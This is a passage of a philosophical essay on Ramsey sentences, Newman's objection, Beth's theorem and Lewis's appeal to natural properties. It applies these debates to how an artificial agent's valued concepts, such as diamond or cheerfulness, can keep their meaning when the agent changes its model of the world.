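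Robinson (2008), in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, argues that moral words lack the kind of anchor that keeps other words stable. The word "water", for example, is anchored by the natural kind it names. Someone who thinks that water always puts out fires is mistaken, because magnesium burns under it, but he is still talking about the same substance as everyone else. Robinson finds nothing in Jackson's theory that anchors "right" in this way. A shared commitment to critical reflection won't do it, because people also disagree about what critical reflection involves. Schroeder (2019), in *A Common Subject for Ethics*, argues that a closely related puzzle has driven much of the history of moral philosophy, namely that no property seems to be a good candidate for what everyone who makes moral claims could be talking about.

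Robinson imagines two people arguing about euthanasia. One holds that human life is sacrosanct, and the other gives more weight to suffering and personal choice. Suppose no amount of reflection would bring them together. If each already means by "right" what those who would eventually agree with him would mean, then the two aren't contradicting each other, and nobody can yet tell which present disputes are like this. If instead present speakers don't belong to any particular future group, "right" is indeterminate about the questions they are arguing over. Robinson thinks the two do disagree in a way, even if their claims are logically compatible.

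Jackson and Pettit reply that every theory of moral language has to admit that two people might mean different things by "right". That is true, but the admission is a more serious problem for their theory. Each descriptive clause added to the definition removes some unintended realisers, but anyone who rejects the clause on reflection then means something else by the word. Clauses against torture cause little trouble, because hardly anyone rejects them. A clause about euthanasia would make the definition more precise by turning a moral disagreement into a verbal one.

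In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith concedes that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he assumed thirty years earlier. His 1994 solution defined a desirable state of affairs as one that everyone would want if their beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism. He now considers his route to that definition a dead end, and tries to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent. Lewis suggested in 1984 that a word can refer to certain basic features of the world even if people's use of it fits them only roughly. If so, people who accept different platitudes could still be talking about the same thing. Smith is tempted by this idea but does not commit to it.

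## Tying the role to observation

The clause about torture prevented "required" and "forbidden" from being swapped only because "torture" kept its ordinary meaning while the moral words became variables. Scientific theories also contain words that can keep their ordinary meaning in this way. Many everyday words apply both to things people can see and to things they can't, and a Ramsey sentence that keeps these words can be false even when all its predictions about observable things are true.

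### Words for seen and unseen things

Philosophers call a term mixed if it applies to both observable and unobservable things. Ketland's example is "part of". A thumb is part of a hand, and both are visible. Blood cells, which are invisible to the naked eye, are part of the thumb, and molecules are part of the blood cells. "Extended" is also mixed, since a pebble and an atom both take up space, and so is "later than", which can relate two breakfasts or two collisions between molecules.

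Ketland's 2004 proof cannot treat a mixed term such as "part of", which applies to both observable and unobservable objects, as a single relation. It splits the term into three relations, depending on whether both objects are observable, only one is, or neither is. Only the relation between observable objects keeps its meaning, and variables replace the other two. Ketland called this result strange, but thought that anyone who wants a strict line between observation and theory has to draw some such distinction.

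Cruse (2005), in *Ramsey sentences, structural realism and trivial realization*, argued that structural realists need not accept the premises of the triviality argument. He held that mixed terms should count as observational and keep their meaning. Melia and Saatsi (2006), in *Ramseyfication and theoretical content*, likewise argued that a structural realist may keep terms such as "is part of", "is located in" and "has velocity v".

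The particle theory of red and blue things shows how much difference this makes. Its Ramsey sentence was true in a world with a tomato, a bluebell, a leaf and two neutrinos in a distant galaxy, but only because a variable had replaced "contains" and could pair the tomato with a neutrino. If "contains" keeps its ordinary meaning, the Ramsey sentence becomes

∃X∃Y [every red thing contains an X, every blue thing contains a Y, and nothing contains both an X and a Y],

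where X and Y still stand for kinds of unobservable object. This is false in the same world, because the tomato contains no neutrino. Yet the observable things are just as the theory predicts, and there are enough unobservable ones. The sentence therefore makes a real claim about the unobservable world, and Ketland's 2004 theorem doesn't apply to it.

Now suppose that the tomato contains two particles, a and b, that the bluebell contains two others, c and d, and that no other particles exist. X can be true of a, of b or of both, and Y of c, of d or of both, so the theory has nine realisers. Unlike with the neutrinos, we cannot exchange the roles of a particle in the tomato and a particle in the bluebell. But the Ramsey sentence would still be true if all four particles were exactly alike. The original theory explained the difference between red and blue things by two kinds of particle, whereas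 its Ramsey sentence requires only that the tomato and the bluebell each have some particle that the other lacks.

### What keeping mixed terms achieves

*Ramsey equivalence* quotes Melia and Saatsi as conceding that, even with mixed terms, some Ramsey sentences "demand too little of the theoretical world".

*Ramsey equivalence* proves a general result that explains why. A theory's terms can be divided in any way into fixed terms and terms that become variables. If the theory has a model that is isomorphic to the world with respect to the fixed terms, its Ramsey sentence is true. The proof takes the matching that preserves the fixed relations and uses it to carry all the others from the model to the world, as Newman did. Because this works for any division, fixing more terms reduces the number of claims that become trivial but never protects a term that is still a variable. Ketland proved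 a similar theorem for mixed terms in 2009 and concluded that keeping them "achieves little".

Demopoulos (2011), in *Three Views of Theoretical Knowledge*, examined the assumptions behind structuralist accounts of theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he replied to Melia and Saatsi that a Ramsey sentence that keeps its mixed terms still adds only a claim about how many things there are to the theory's observational content. The world with two neutrinos is a counterexample if "observational content" covers only observable things. The reply is correct if the phrase covers everything the theory implies in its fixed vocabulary, including that tomatoes contain particles. Van Fraassen would not accept that as observational. So keeping mixed terms prevents structural realism from collapsing into constructive empiricism, but only by making claims about unobservable things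 in words that everyone already understands.

Melia and Saatsi also considered restricting the variables to natural properties, but their preferred solution was to add phrases such as "it is physically necessary that". Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, discusses their example, a theory on which the things with an unobservable property J are exactly the things with an observable property I. Its Ramsey sentence, ∃X∀x(Xx ↔ Ix), is trivial, so they strengthen it to

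∃X L∀x(Xx ↔ Ix),

where L means "it is physically necessary that". A set that merely happens to have the same members as I no longer fills the role. But I itself does, because the things with I necessarily have I. Unless something prevents X from being I, the stronger sentence is trivial too.

Smithson raises two further problems. First, scientists revise claims about necessity, like other claims. They once thought that Newton's law of gravitation held for any two bodies, but general relativity showed that it breaks down for extremely massive ones. Second, a structural realist has to decide where to put L. Someone who had only the Ramsey sentence of an unfamiliar theory couldn't tell which of its correlations were laws. To find out, she would apparently need to know what the theoretical terms mean, and structural realists say people don't have that knowledge.

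### How much of a theory is empirical

Worrall and Zahar let only observational terms keep their meaning. They argued in 2001 that a Ramsey sentence expresses a theory's empirical content, and that this content is rich enough for a kind of realism. Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, traces the apparent triviality to a mistake by Russell, who used observations to infer the structure of the world and then described that structure without any observational terms. If Russell had kept "red" and "blue" in the description, an observation could have refuted it.

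Zahar's example is a theory of the form "every F is T, and every T is K", where F and K are observational and T is theoretical. The landlady from earlier could hold such a theory about her lodgers:

1. Everyone who smiles at breakfast is cheerful.
2. Everyone who is cheerful whistles on the stairs.

If some property connects smiling with whistling in this way, every smiler whistles. Conversely, if every smiler whistles, smiling itself can serve as the connecting property. So the Ramsey sentence is equivalent to "Everyone who smiles at breakfast whistles on the stairs".

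Suppose the landlady has a report on every lodger there will ever be, and all of these lodgers both smile and whistle. Zahar points out that the reports still don't imply the generalisation, because they don't rule out a further lodger who smiles but never whistles. The Ramsey sentence therefore contains more than the reports and a claim about number. One could include the generalisation in the theory's empirical basis, but Zahar replies that no set of observations can fully verify a universal statement. Some logical positivists were so strict about this that they treated universal statements as rules of inference, neither true nor false.

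In *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, Ketland objects that defenders of this view redefine empiricism much more strictly than van Fraassen does. A constructive empiricist who accepts the landlady's theory already believes that every smiler whistles, because smiling and whistling are observable. Ketland's criticism seems decisive. Zahar shows that a Ramsey sentence goes beyond the evidence, but so does any prediction. Realists and van Fraassen disagree about whether to believe in the unobservable states that theories describe. The landlady's Ramsey sentence can be true even if nobody has ever been cheerful.

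Zahar also discusses Jane English's result that two Ramsey sentences can't contradict each other if all their observational consequences are true. This doesn't trouble him, since a single set can have both an algebraic and a topological structure. To choose between two such theories, he appeals to a principle he finds in Poincaré and Einstein, that the more unified theory is more likely to reflect reality. This is reasonable advice for a physicist, but it doesn't come from observation. In *Ramsification and Inductive Inference*, Raatikainen reviews a separate objection to the view that a Ramsey sentence captures a theory's whole content, which is that replacing theoretical terms with variables may destroy inductive connections between theory and observation, even though the deductive consequences for observation stay the same.

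### Relations that people can experience

One could limit what the variables stand for instead of keeping particular words fixed. Carnap did this by requiring relations to be "founded", meaning natural and open to experience. Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, revive the idea but treat foundedness as an empirical concept, not a logical one as Carnap did. They argue that logical notions apply whatever the world is like, so a logical notion couldn't exclude any interpretation. On their account, an arbitrary pairing of the tomato with a distant neutrino isn't founded, because nobody can experience that relation.

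Bueno and Meier admit that this means giving up pure structuralism. They don't consider it much of a loss, because they think a structural description makes little sense until someone specifies what it describes. They allow three readings of "experience". The narrowest covers only relations observable with the naked eye. A broader one adds relations observed through instruments that work sufficiently like sight, and the broadest includes everything instruments can detect.

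On the narrowest reading, the objection disappears only because the theory no longer attributes relations to unobservable things. The broadest reading keeps these relations but needs an account of detection. Smithson, following Grover Maxwell, gives the example of a theory on which a suitably placed Geiger counter clicks if a radium atom decays. If variables replace "is a radium atom" and "decays", the Ramsey sentence is true even if no counter clicks, because the variables can stand for properties that nothing has. Detecting decay with the counter would rule out this empty interpretation. But to explain why a click counts as detecting decay, we have to say that the decay causes the click.

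Bueno and Meier's example is the theory of collisions, which assigns a mass to each particle in a finite set, and a velocity just before and just after a collision. They argue that the theory isn't trivial because it specifies that its objects are particles. That is true, but "particle" and "mass" are then fixed terms, and Newman's argument never applied to fixed terms. Fixing only the velocities is more instructive, because it shows what they imply about the masses. Suppose that total momentum stays the same, and that when two particles collide, one slows down by 3 metres per second and the other speeds up by 1 in the same direction. The second particle must then have three times the mass of the first. The velocities determine only this ratio, since doubling both masses also satisfies the law. A particle that never collides with anything can have any mass.

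### Beth's theorem

In 1953 the logician Evert Beth proved a theorem about the opposite case, in which the fixed terms do settle a further term. It applies to first-order theories, whose variables range over objects and not over properties. Let T be such a theory, and let P be one of its terms. Suppose that whenever two models of T have the same objects and give the fixed terms the same extensions, they also give P the same extension. Beth's theorem states that there is then a formula δ(x), containing only fixed terms and logical vocabulary, such that T implies

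∀x(Px ↔ δ(x)).

A statement of this form is an explicit definition of P. The converse implies that no such definition exists if two models interpret all the fixed terms the same way but interpret P differently.

Suppose that the landlady has five lodgers. Two both smile and whistle, two only whistle, and one does neither. By her two axioms, the smilers are cheerful and the lodger who does neither isn't, but each of the other two whistlers could be cheerful or not. "Cheerful" therefore has four possible extensions, and the theory doesn't define it. Now consider a stronger theory with a third axiom:

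3. Everyone who whistles on the stairs smiles at breakfast.

This axiom doesn't mention cheerfulness, and none of the three axioms looks like a definition. But in every model of the stronger theory, the smilers, the cheerful people and the whistlers are the same people. By Beth's theorem, cheerfulness must therefore have an explicit definition, and one is that a person is cheerful if and only if she smiles at breakfast.

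The usual proof for a theory with finitely many axioms starts by writing the theory out twice, once with P and once with a new term P′. If there are other theoretical terms, the second copy needs new versions of them too. Since the fixed terms settle the extension, the two copies together imply that whatever is P is also P′. In other words,

T(P) ∧ Px implies T(P′) → P′x.

The logician William Craig published a theorem in 1957 showing that whenever one formula implies another, there is an intermediate formula that uses only the terms they share. Here the shared terms are the fixed terms, so there is a formula δ(x) in those terms that follows from T(P) ∧ Px and implies T(P′) → P′x. If we change P′ back to P, T and δ(x) together imply Px. T and Px together also imply δ(x), so δ(x) defines P in T. In the landlady's case, the intermediate formula is "x smiles at breakfast", because anyone who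 is cheerful whistles and therefore smiles, and in the second copy too, anyone who smiles is cheerful.

### Open or reducible

This creates a dilemma for an agent whose valued concept is only a role in a first-order theory. If the fixed terms don't settle the concept's extension in every model, the theory can leave open which situations are better. If they do, the concept is shorthand for something in the fixed vocabulary. With two axioms, the landlady's theory leaves open whether a lodger who whistles but doesn't smile is the kind she wants. Adding the third axiom settles this, but then she just wants lodgers who smile at breakfast, and she could get them by offering a rent discount for smiling.

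She would object that people who smile for a discount aren't necessarily cheerful. But then she must give up the first axiom or admit that her concept of cheerfulness contains more than the axioms do, and most people would probably do both.

The dilemma still allows a theory to settle by luck who is cheerful, because Beth's condition concerns *every* model. Suppose the landlady holds only the first two axioms, but all her present lodgers who whistle also happen to smile. Only one set of lodgers then fits the role, although the theory doesn't define "cheerful". The landlady can act on her preference for now, but if one of the whistlers stops smiling, the theory will no longer determine whether that lodger is cheerful.

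A definition in fixed terms isn't always a loss, either. Lewis wanted to define theoretical terms in the old vocabulary, and physiologists lose nothing by defining a hormone as the substance that a certain gland secretes. Defining cheerfulness as smiling seems wrong because it leaves out how people feel. If the fixed vocabulary included words for feelings, a definition of cheerfulness might be acceptable.

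Beth's theorem doesn't apply directly to predictive models, which give probabilities, but in these models too, the fixed terms either determine the valued variable or leave it partly open. A latent variable that copies the first referee's report is a function of the observations, but the hidden coin Z isn't, because mixed reports leave its value uncertain. More independent referees would reduce the uncertainty, and in the limit of infinitely many, Z is a function of the reports, except in cases with a total probability of zero.

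### Which terms an agent could keep

An artificial agent's most obvious fixed terms are its acts and sensor readings, which de Blanc held constant when he matched one model with another. If these fully determine a valued concept such as diamond, the agent's utility depends only on a record of acts and readings, much like the landlady's u(x), and the agent values a convincing picture of a diamond as much as a diamond. If they don't, several candidates for diamond remain. Acts and readings are also of little use as fixed terms if the agent treats the meaning of its readings as open to revision. Zahar notes that a theory with no independently anchored terms places hopelessly weak constraints on the world.

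Mixed terms would let the agent value much more. Suppose it keeps "part of", "nearest to" and ordinary geometry, and describes diamond as a solid in which each atom has four nearest neighbours at the corners of a tetrahedron. Crystals of silicon and germanium also fit this description. But if the agent can compare lengths, it can add that neighbouring atoms are about 0.154 nanometres apart. The distance is about 0.235 nanometres in silicon and slightly larger in germanium. The agent can then distinguish diamond from both without a word for carbon, and it can care about diamonds buried where no sensor will reach them. It still can't distinguish carbon-12 from carbon-14, because their crystals have almost exactly the same spacing.

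The best case is an agent that can keep the valued concept itself. The landlady knows from her own experience what it is like to be cheerful, and she applies the same word to her lodgers. If "cheerful" has a meaning independent of her theory, smiles and whistles are only evidence of cheerfulness, and she doesn't need to define it by its role. Structural realists can't use this solution for unobservable properties without giving up their view that people know only structure, but someone who only wants to know what she values can use any word she understands.

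However, "cheerful" and "part of" have to apply beyond the cases in which the agent learned them. An agent might learn "part of" from thumbs and hands, but many relations match parthood for every object the agent has seen and differ from it for atoms. Winnie relied on the same freedom in interpreting "bigger than", and Lewis replied that the phrase keeps its ordinary meaning when applied to molecules. His reply is plausible for speakers of English, who already use the phrase that way. But if an agent has learned its concepts from a finite set of examples, something other than those examples has to determine how the concepts apply to new cases.

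## Requiring the concept to pick out a natural property

Lewis thought that a word refers to the candidate that best combines fitting its use with being natural, so the world helps settle what the examples leave open. A property is natural to the extent that the things that have it really resemble each other. Having a certain electric charge is as natural as a property can be, being made of silver is somewhat natural, and being either a teaspoon or a toothache is hardly natural at all. If any collection of things counts as a property, then properties, in Lewis's words, "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*).

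### Putnam's argument

Lewis developed this view in 1983 and 1984, partly in reply to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, argued that a theory that passes every possible test can't be false. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. People's words refer to whatever makes their whole theory of the world true, and nothing else settles what they refer to.
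2. A consistent theory is true in some model.
3. If the world contains enough things, we can carry the model's relations across to it.
4. So the theory is true of the world on an interpretation that counts as correct.

Step 3 is Newman's construction, and Lewis credits Newman with anticipating the argument, which Putnam applied to a whole language. Lewis's earlier method used old words to define a few new ones, but in step 1 every word is new, including "red" and "part of", so no words with fixed meanings remain to limit what the new ones can refer to. Sider (2022) gives an example in *Dasgupta's Detonation*. "All cows are mammals" is true if "cow" refers to jelly beans, as long as "mammal" refers to a collection that includes them all. With enough adjustments like this, everything people say about cows can be true of jelly beans.

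The proof never uses the assumption that the theory has passed any tests, so it would show that any consistent theory is true, even a bad one. Lewis considered this conclusion incredible and inferred that step 1 is false. Something besides the truth of the theory must constrain what words refer to.

Putnam replied that any such proposal is "just more theory", meaning that we can add it to the theory and reinterpret it along with everything else. Suppose someone suggests that "cow" refers to the animals that cause people to say "cow". We can match each cow with a jelly bean and let "cause" stand for a relation that holds between a jelly bean and an utterance whenever the matching cow caused the utterance. The added sentence is then true of jelly beans too.

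### A constraint from outside the theory

Lewis answered that Putnam had confused two requirements. The first is that the sentence "words refer to their causes" must be true on some interpretation, and this is as easy to meet as Putnam thought. The second is that words must actually refer to their causes. Changing what "cause" means doesn't meet the second requirement, just as a driver can't comply with a ban on drunk driving by deciding that "drunk" means "asleep".

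Lewis saw two reasons why people might still side with Putnam. The first is that the rules of debate let the sceptic respond to any constraint a realist describes by asking how the words of the description got their meaning. The realist can never end the debate, but the description may still be correct. The second is the belief that people decide how their language works, so any constraint must rest on something they have said or thought. Lewis rejected this belief. He wrote that what people say and think doesn't determine what they refer to, or even how reference is determined.

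Many philosophers would choose a causal constraint on reference. Lewis preferred a constraint he credited to G. H. Merrill, which requires the referents themselves to be natural enough. In the simplest version, an interpretation counts only if each predicate stands for things that share a natural property. Natural properties are scarce, so a consistent theory may have no such interpretation and can therefore be false.

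The Ramsey sentence of the particle theory of colour was true of a tomato and a bluebell whose particles were all exactly alike, even when we kept the ordinary meaning of "contains", because X could be any collection of particles. If X and Y must be natural properties, the sentence is false of them, since no natural property distinguishes particles that are exactly alike. Lewis made the same point in 1983 about neutrinos. The discovery that neutrinos come in more than one kind was surprising, although everyone already knew that different neutrinos belong to different collections.

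Lewis wanted naturalness to come in degrees, because most words stand for properties that don't appear in fundamental physics. People talked about sticks, cats and stars long before they had words for the properties of quarks. He therefore held that the correct interpretation best balances the naturalness of the referents against the truth of what people say. This balance is vague, so Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy remains. Putnam called the view "spooky" and "medieval-sounding".

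### Four readings of one donation

Lewis thought that the same problem arises for beliefs and desires, and that naturalness is part of the solution too. For an agent's values, this matters more than what its words mean.

Suppose Ines can give money to a famine charity or keep it, and she will never learn what happened to the strangers it might have fed. She gives. The obvious explanation is that she wants the strangers to be fed and thinks this has a probability of 0.9 if she gives and 0.2 if she doesn't. If getting what she wants has a utility of 1, giving has an expected utility of 0.9 and keeping the money has 0.2. But other combinations of desire and belief yield the same two numbers:

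| What Ines wants | Her probability that the strangers are fed if she gives | … if she keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| The strangers are fed | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| The strangers go hungry | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Fed if she gives, hungry if she doesn't | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Hungry if she gives, fed if she doesn't | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In every row, Ines thinks she has a 90% chance of getting what she wants if she gives and a 20% chance if she doesn't, because wherever her belief is odd, her desire is odd in a way that compensates for it.

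Lewis's general argument treats two possible worlds as equivalent if the person has the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both. If we exchange the probabilities and utilities of equivalent worlds, the new beliefs and desires explain her behaviour exactly as well as the old ones. Examining her brain might show which internal state led her to give, but what that state represents differs across the four rows.

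The last two desires are gerrymandered, because fed strangers in one case and hungry strangers in the other have little in common. Lewis's own example is a desire to live a long time unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. He thought that a correct interpretation avoids attributing such desires unless there is a specific reason to. Without a presumption in favour of natural properties, he thought, there would be no fact about what anyone desires. He was not offering a psychological hypothesis that people happen to like natural properties.

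A naturalness requirement can't exclude the second row by itself, however, because being hungry is about as natural as being fed. It can't prevent a swap of "required" and "forbidden" by itself either. Lewis excluded desires of this kind with a broader principle of charity, under which we attribute to people the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who has lived their life. If Ines has read that famine relief usually works, she probably doesn't believe that it starves people.

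The presumption also helps with concepts learned from finitely many examples. Lewis discusses Saul Kripke's puzzle about "quaddition", which matches addition for small numbers but always gives 5 when either number is large enough. A person's past sums may fit both. Lewis held that she is adding, because quaddition is less natural and nothing about her specifically favours it. She could intend to quadd only if she did something that doesn't fit addition, such as deciding to tease philosophers. By the same reasoning, however natural addition is, a trained machine isn't adding if it has a mechanism that switches to 5 above a certain size.

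Naturalness may also help decide whether someone who values the hormone in Lewis's earlier account values its role or the substance that fills it. Lewis argued in 1983 that a property such as "containing whatever plays the role of heat" is far less natural than "containing fast-moving molecules", because very different things could play that role. So a desire is more likely to be for the substance, other things being equal. But they often aren't equal, since a patient who wants the hormone presumably wants it for what it does.

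### What structural realists can't borrow

For a structural realist, the difficulty with this solution is knowing which properties are natural. *Ramsey equivalence* quotes Psillos's objection that picking out the important relations means going beyond structure to say what the relations are. Smithson adds that scientists have often been wrong about which properties are natural. Being green and being hot once seemed natural, but each turned out to cover several different physical conditions, and the same could happen to having mass. Lewis later connected natural properties with fundamental causal powers, which would give physicists a way to look for them, but Jonathan Schaffer denies there is reason to think physics has found the fundamental ones.

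This objection is less damaging to Lewis himself. His constraint applies whether or not the thinker knows about it, so Ines can want strangers to be fed without knowing how natural that property is. The difficulty returns when an agent replaces its model. It then has to work out which candidate in the new model its old concept picked out, and for that it needs at least a rough idea of which candidates are natural.

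Demopoulos objected that theories also make significant claims about relations that aren't natural. Suppose a vet says that some poison killed all the sheep in a field. If one sheep ate arsenic, another ate yew and a third ate foxglove, the vet is right, but perhaps no natural property unites the three substances. If none does, the Ramsey sentence of her theory would be false when its variables range only over natural properties. Allowing for degrees of naturalness weakens the objection, since being poisonous is much more natural than being a teaspoon or a toothache. But each relaxation of the standard also admits some unintended realisers.

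*Ramsey equivalence* grants the restriction for the sake of argument and asks when two theories would then have the same structure. If a Ramsey sentence captures a theory's structural content, two theories should have the same structure exactly when their Ramsey sentences are logically equivalent. This test is too lenient when the variables can stand for any collection, because it counts any two theories as having the same structure if they agree about observable things and about how many things there are.

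The simplest restriction lets the variables range over some chosen collection of properties, which need not include every property that a formula can define. Compare these two theories:

- Exactly one thing is charged.
- Exactly one thing isn't neutral.

"Exactly one thing is charged" and "everything except one thing is neutral" are two wordings of one theory if "neutral" just means "not charged". Their Ramsey sentences are "some property belongs to exactly one thing" and "some property belongs to everything except one thing". If only natural properties count, and being charged is natural but being neutral isn't, the first Ramsey sentence can be true while the second is false. *Ramsey equivalence* concludes that counting only natural properties is too strict, because it separates theories that differ only in which terms they define.

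Henkin's reading removes the difference by adding every property that a formula can define, so if it includes being charged, it also includes not being charged. But this makes it too lenient again. The theory "Some things are charged and some aren't" has a Ramsey sentence that is true whenever there are at least two things, because being identical to one of them can serve as the property. The theory "There are at least two things, and all of them are charged" has an equivalent Ramsey sentence, although a world in which everything is charged seems to lack a distinction that the first theory describes. *Ramsey equivalence* argues that Henkin's reading also risks collapsing into the unrestricted one, and expresses doubt that any amendment will work.

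These results count heavily against using Ramsey sentences to say what a theory's structure is, but Lewis wasn't trying to do that. He could accept part of the strict verdict, because he thought that physicists also make a claim about which properties are natural when they choose their basic vocabulary. The verdict is harder to accept for values. If the total amount of matter is fixed, an agent that wants as much diamond as possible makes the same choices as one that wants as little non-diamond as possible. It would be strange if only the first agent's concept referred to anything, just because diamond is natural enough and non-diamond isn't.

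### Why naturalness should matter

In *Realism and the Absence of Value*, Dasgupta raises a more basic problem. Philosophers who believe in natural properties also think that scientists should look for laws involving them, and he finds no satisfactory explanation of why scientists should. He suggests returning to a view like Nelson Goodman's, on which the world is a "structureless mess" and people impose their own categories on it.

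The challenge is modelled on Goodman's "grue". Something is grue if it is green and people first examine it before 2050, or if it is blue and they don't. Sider describes a family of similar distortions. "Shmatural" properties stand to natural ones as grue stands to green. Just as words refer to natural properties and scientists ought to look for laws, words "shmefer" to shmatural properties and scientists "shmought" to look for "shmlaws". Whatever a realist says in favour of naturalness, Dasgupta can make a parallel statement in favour of shmaturalness, so the choice between them begins to look arbitrary.

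One response is that scientists asked what they ought to do, and nobody cares what they shmought to do. Sider thinks the argument should reach this conclusion, but only after a realist has shown that the choice of meaning isn't arbitrary. Some bars serve a drink made with apple liqueur and call it a martini. Whether it really is a martini isn't an objective question, because people could have used "martini" more narrowly for the same purposes, and neither meaning is more natural. But if Mars contains a single atom of lithium, it is an objective fact that Mars contains lithium. Someone could define "lithium-minus" as lithium apart from that atom, but lithium-minus is a much less natural property. For Sider, a rival meaning makes a claim less objective only if it could do the same job and is just as natural. He assumes that the correct account of what scientists ought to do mentions natural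 properties. Replacing them with shmatural ones then gives a much less natural relation, so the rival meaning doesn't make claims about what scientists ought to do less objective.

Sider's defence relies on naturalness to explain why naturalness matters, and he admits that Dasgupta could respond with a notion of "shmobjectivity". He answers that the realist needed only to show that the value of naturalness is objective, and that shmobjectivity is another change of subject. This seems enough to show that the realist's position is coherent, but it wouldn't persuade anyone who began by doubting that naturalness matters.

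The result for desire is similar. We could say that Ines "shmesires" whatever a shmatural interpretation assigns to her. Someone who wants to help her then has to decide whether to serve her desires or her shmesires. Lewis's theory identifies her desires but gives no further reason to serve them. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes a related point about morality. If we ought to do something that a rival notion of "ought" forbids, the greater naturalness of our notion only raises the question of why naturalness should decide what we do.

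### The no-miracles reply

Smithson offers structural realists a defence that doesn't mention naturalness and starts from an argument many of them already accept. Putnam stated the argument in 1975, writing that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, Fresnel's theory of light correctly predicted a bright spot at the centre of a small disc's shadow. According to the argument, this success would be a miracle unless something with roughly the structure Fresnel described had caused the spot.

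The relations that Newman assembled, such as a pairing of tomatoes with distant neutrinos, can have the right structure, but they don't cause or explain anyone's successful predictions. Smithson concludes that structural realists make two claims, that some unobserved relations have a certain structure and that the no-miracles argument supports the existence of those relations. Only the first claim is trivial. In a theory of inheritance in peas, for example, "plants with property X are tall" becomes "plants with property X are tall, and the no-miracles argument gives direct evidence of this". The phrase about evidence keeps its ordinary meaning when variables replace the theoretical terms.

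The reply has the same weaknesses as the no-miracles argument. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, including Colin Howson, object that nobody can tell how likely a successful theory is to be true without knowing how common true theories are to begin with. But if the argument works at all, Smithson has shown that these structural realists make a substantial claim.

Smithson's reply does less to determine what a term refers to, because it relies on causal explanation and more than one property may be a cause. For example, a talent for seeming cheerful would explain the agreement among the landlady's referees as well as real cheerfulness would, and both may be causes of it.

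### Friendship, fairness and welfare

Most of what people value is far less natural than charge and mass. Lewis held that less natural properties get their naturalness from chains of definitions that connect them to the most natural ones. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains that the shorter a property's shortest definition in perfectly natural terms, the more natural the property is. A definition of friendship in terms of particles and fields, if there is one, would be extremely long, so friendship would be much less natural than charge or mass.

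A long definition is no objection by itself, because only the comparison with other candidates matters. "Friendship, except in leap years" is less natural than friendship because its definition adds a clause. Lewis said of quaddition that it is "worse by a disjunction", and the same is true of most gerrymandered values. But a value with a long definition risks losing to a candidate with a shorter one. "Contains an even number of electrons" is far shorter than any definition of friendship, and only the things people say about their friends count against it. Sider's example of cows and jelly beans shows that a misinterpretation can often be repaired by changing the interpretation of other words, and nobody has shown that the intended scheme always has the shortest definitions in total. Williams (2005) considers Lewis's proposal well motivated but severely limited.

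The more realistic rivals are also harder to separate. Welfare might consist in pleasure or in getting what one wants. A fair division might give everyone an equal share or give more to those who need more. "Equal shares" probably has the shorter definition, but people who think it fair to give an injured child more medicine aren't misusing the word. Where people use "fair" in different ways, a naturalness requirement would select whichever candidate is easier to define, which is a poor way to settle a moral question. Sider thinks maximising utility and obeying Kant's categorical imperative are probably about equally natural. If either could be what "right" means, he accepts that some claims about what is right aren't objective. He also says that his defence of naturalness would survive if moral properties were much less natural than economic ones.

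Human values fit more easily with another conception of naturalness, proposed by Schaffer and discussed by Smithson, on which natural properties are those that figure in people's scientific understanding of the world. Psychologists and economists study friendship and welfare, so both might qualify without any definition in terms of particles. But the list of natural properties would then change with the science. Properties of the ether were once on it, for example. An agent therefore couldn't rely on the list to keep its values steady through a change of theory.

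### Can short descriptions replace natural properties?

An engineer without a list of natural properties could instead prefer the candidate with the shortest description. This gives the right answer for carbon. In a language with words for protons and neutrons, "nucleus with six protons" is shorter than "nucleus with six protons and six neutrons", so the old word "carbon" would cover carbon-14 as well as carbon-12, as chemists intend.

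The answer changes in a different language. If a language has a name for each kind of nucleus but no words for protons and neutrons, carbon-12 takes one word, while carbon in general takes a list of carbon-12, carbon-13, carbon-14 and a dozen or so short-lived kinds. Likewise, in Goodman's example, "grue" needs a clause about 2050 if the basic words are "green" and "blue", but "green" needs one if the basic words are "grue" and "bleen".

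Lewis noticed the problem in 1983 while working on laws of nature. He held that the laws are the regularities in whichever true theory best combines simplicity with information. But we can make any theory simple by inventing a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. The theory then reduces to the axiom ∀x Fx. Lewis therefore allowed only words for perfectly natural properties in the axioms. On his view, then, description length measures naturalness only in a language whose basic words already name natural properties, so it can't replace the appeal to those properties.

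A theorem about computer languages limits how much the choice matters. If L₁(x) and L₂(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs that produce x in two general-purpose languages, then

|L₁(x) − L₂(x)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the two languages but not on x. The reason is that a program in one language can always begin with a translator for the other, and c is the length of the longer of the two translators needed. This guarantees rough agreement about objects whose descriptions are much longer than c. It guarantees nothing about a close contest. If c is 10,000 bits, and a test for being cheerful is 200 bits shorter than a test for seeming cheerful in one language, it may be longer in the other.

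Engineers could count a concept as simple if the agent can express it briefly in its own vocabulary. Researchers who study neural networks do something similar when they require a linear map between a network's internal states and a proposed concept. Such a rule is definite, and it excludes most gerrymandered candidates if the agent's vocabulary is reasonable. But it measures what is easy for that agent to represent, so an agent that had learned to think in terms of grue would count grue as simple. Also, when an agent adopts a new model, its vocabulary changes just when it needs a stable way to compare the candidates.

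## Requiring the right causal role

We can also identify a concept's referent by what it does, whatever vocabulary the agent has. For example, carbon burns, arsenic kills sheep, and a candidate's cheerfulness leads referees to write favourable reports. Newman's construction yields relations with the right structure, but relations assembled from arbitrary pairs don't cause anything.

### Copying a pattern of causes

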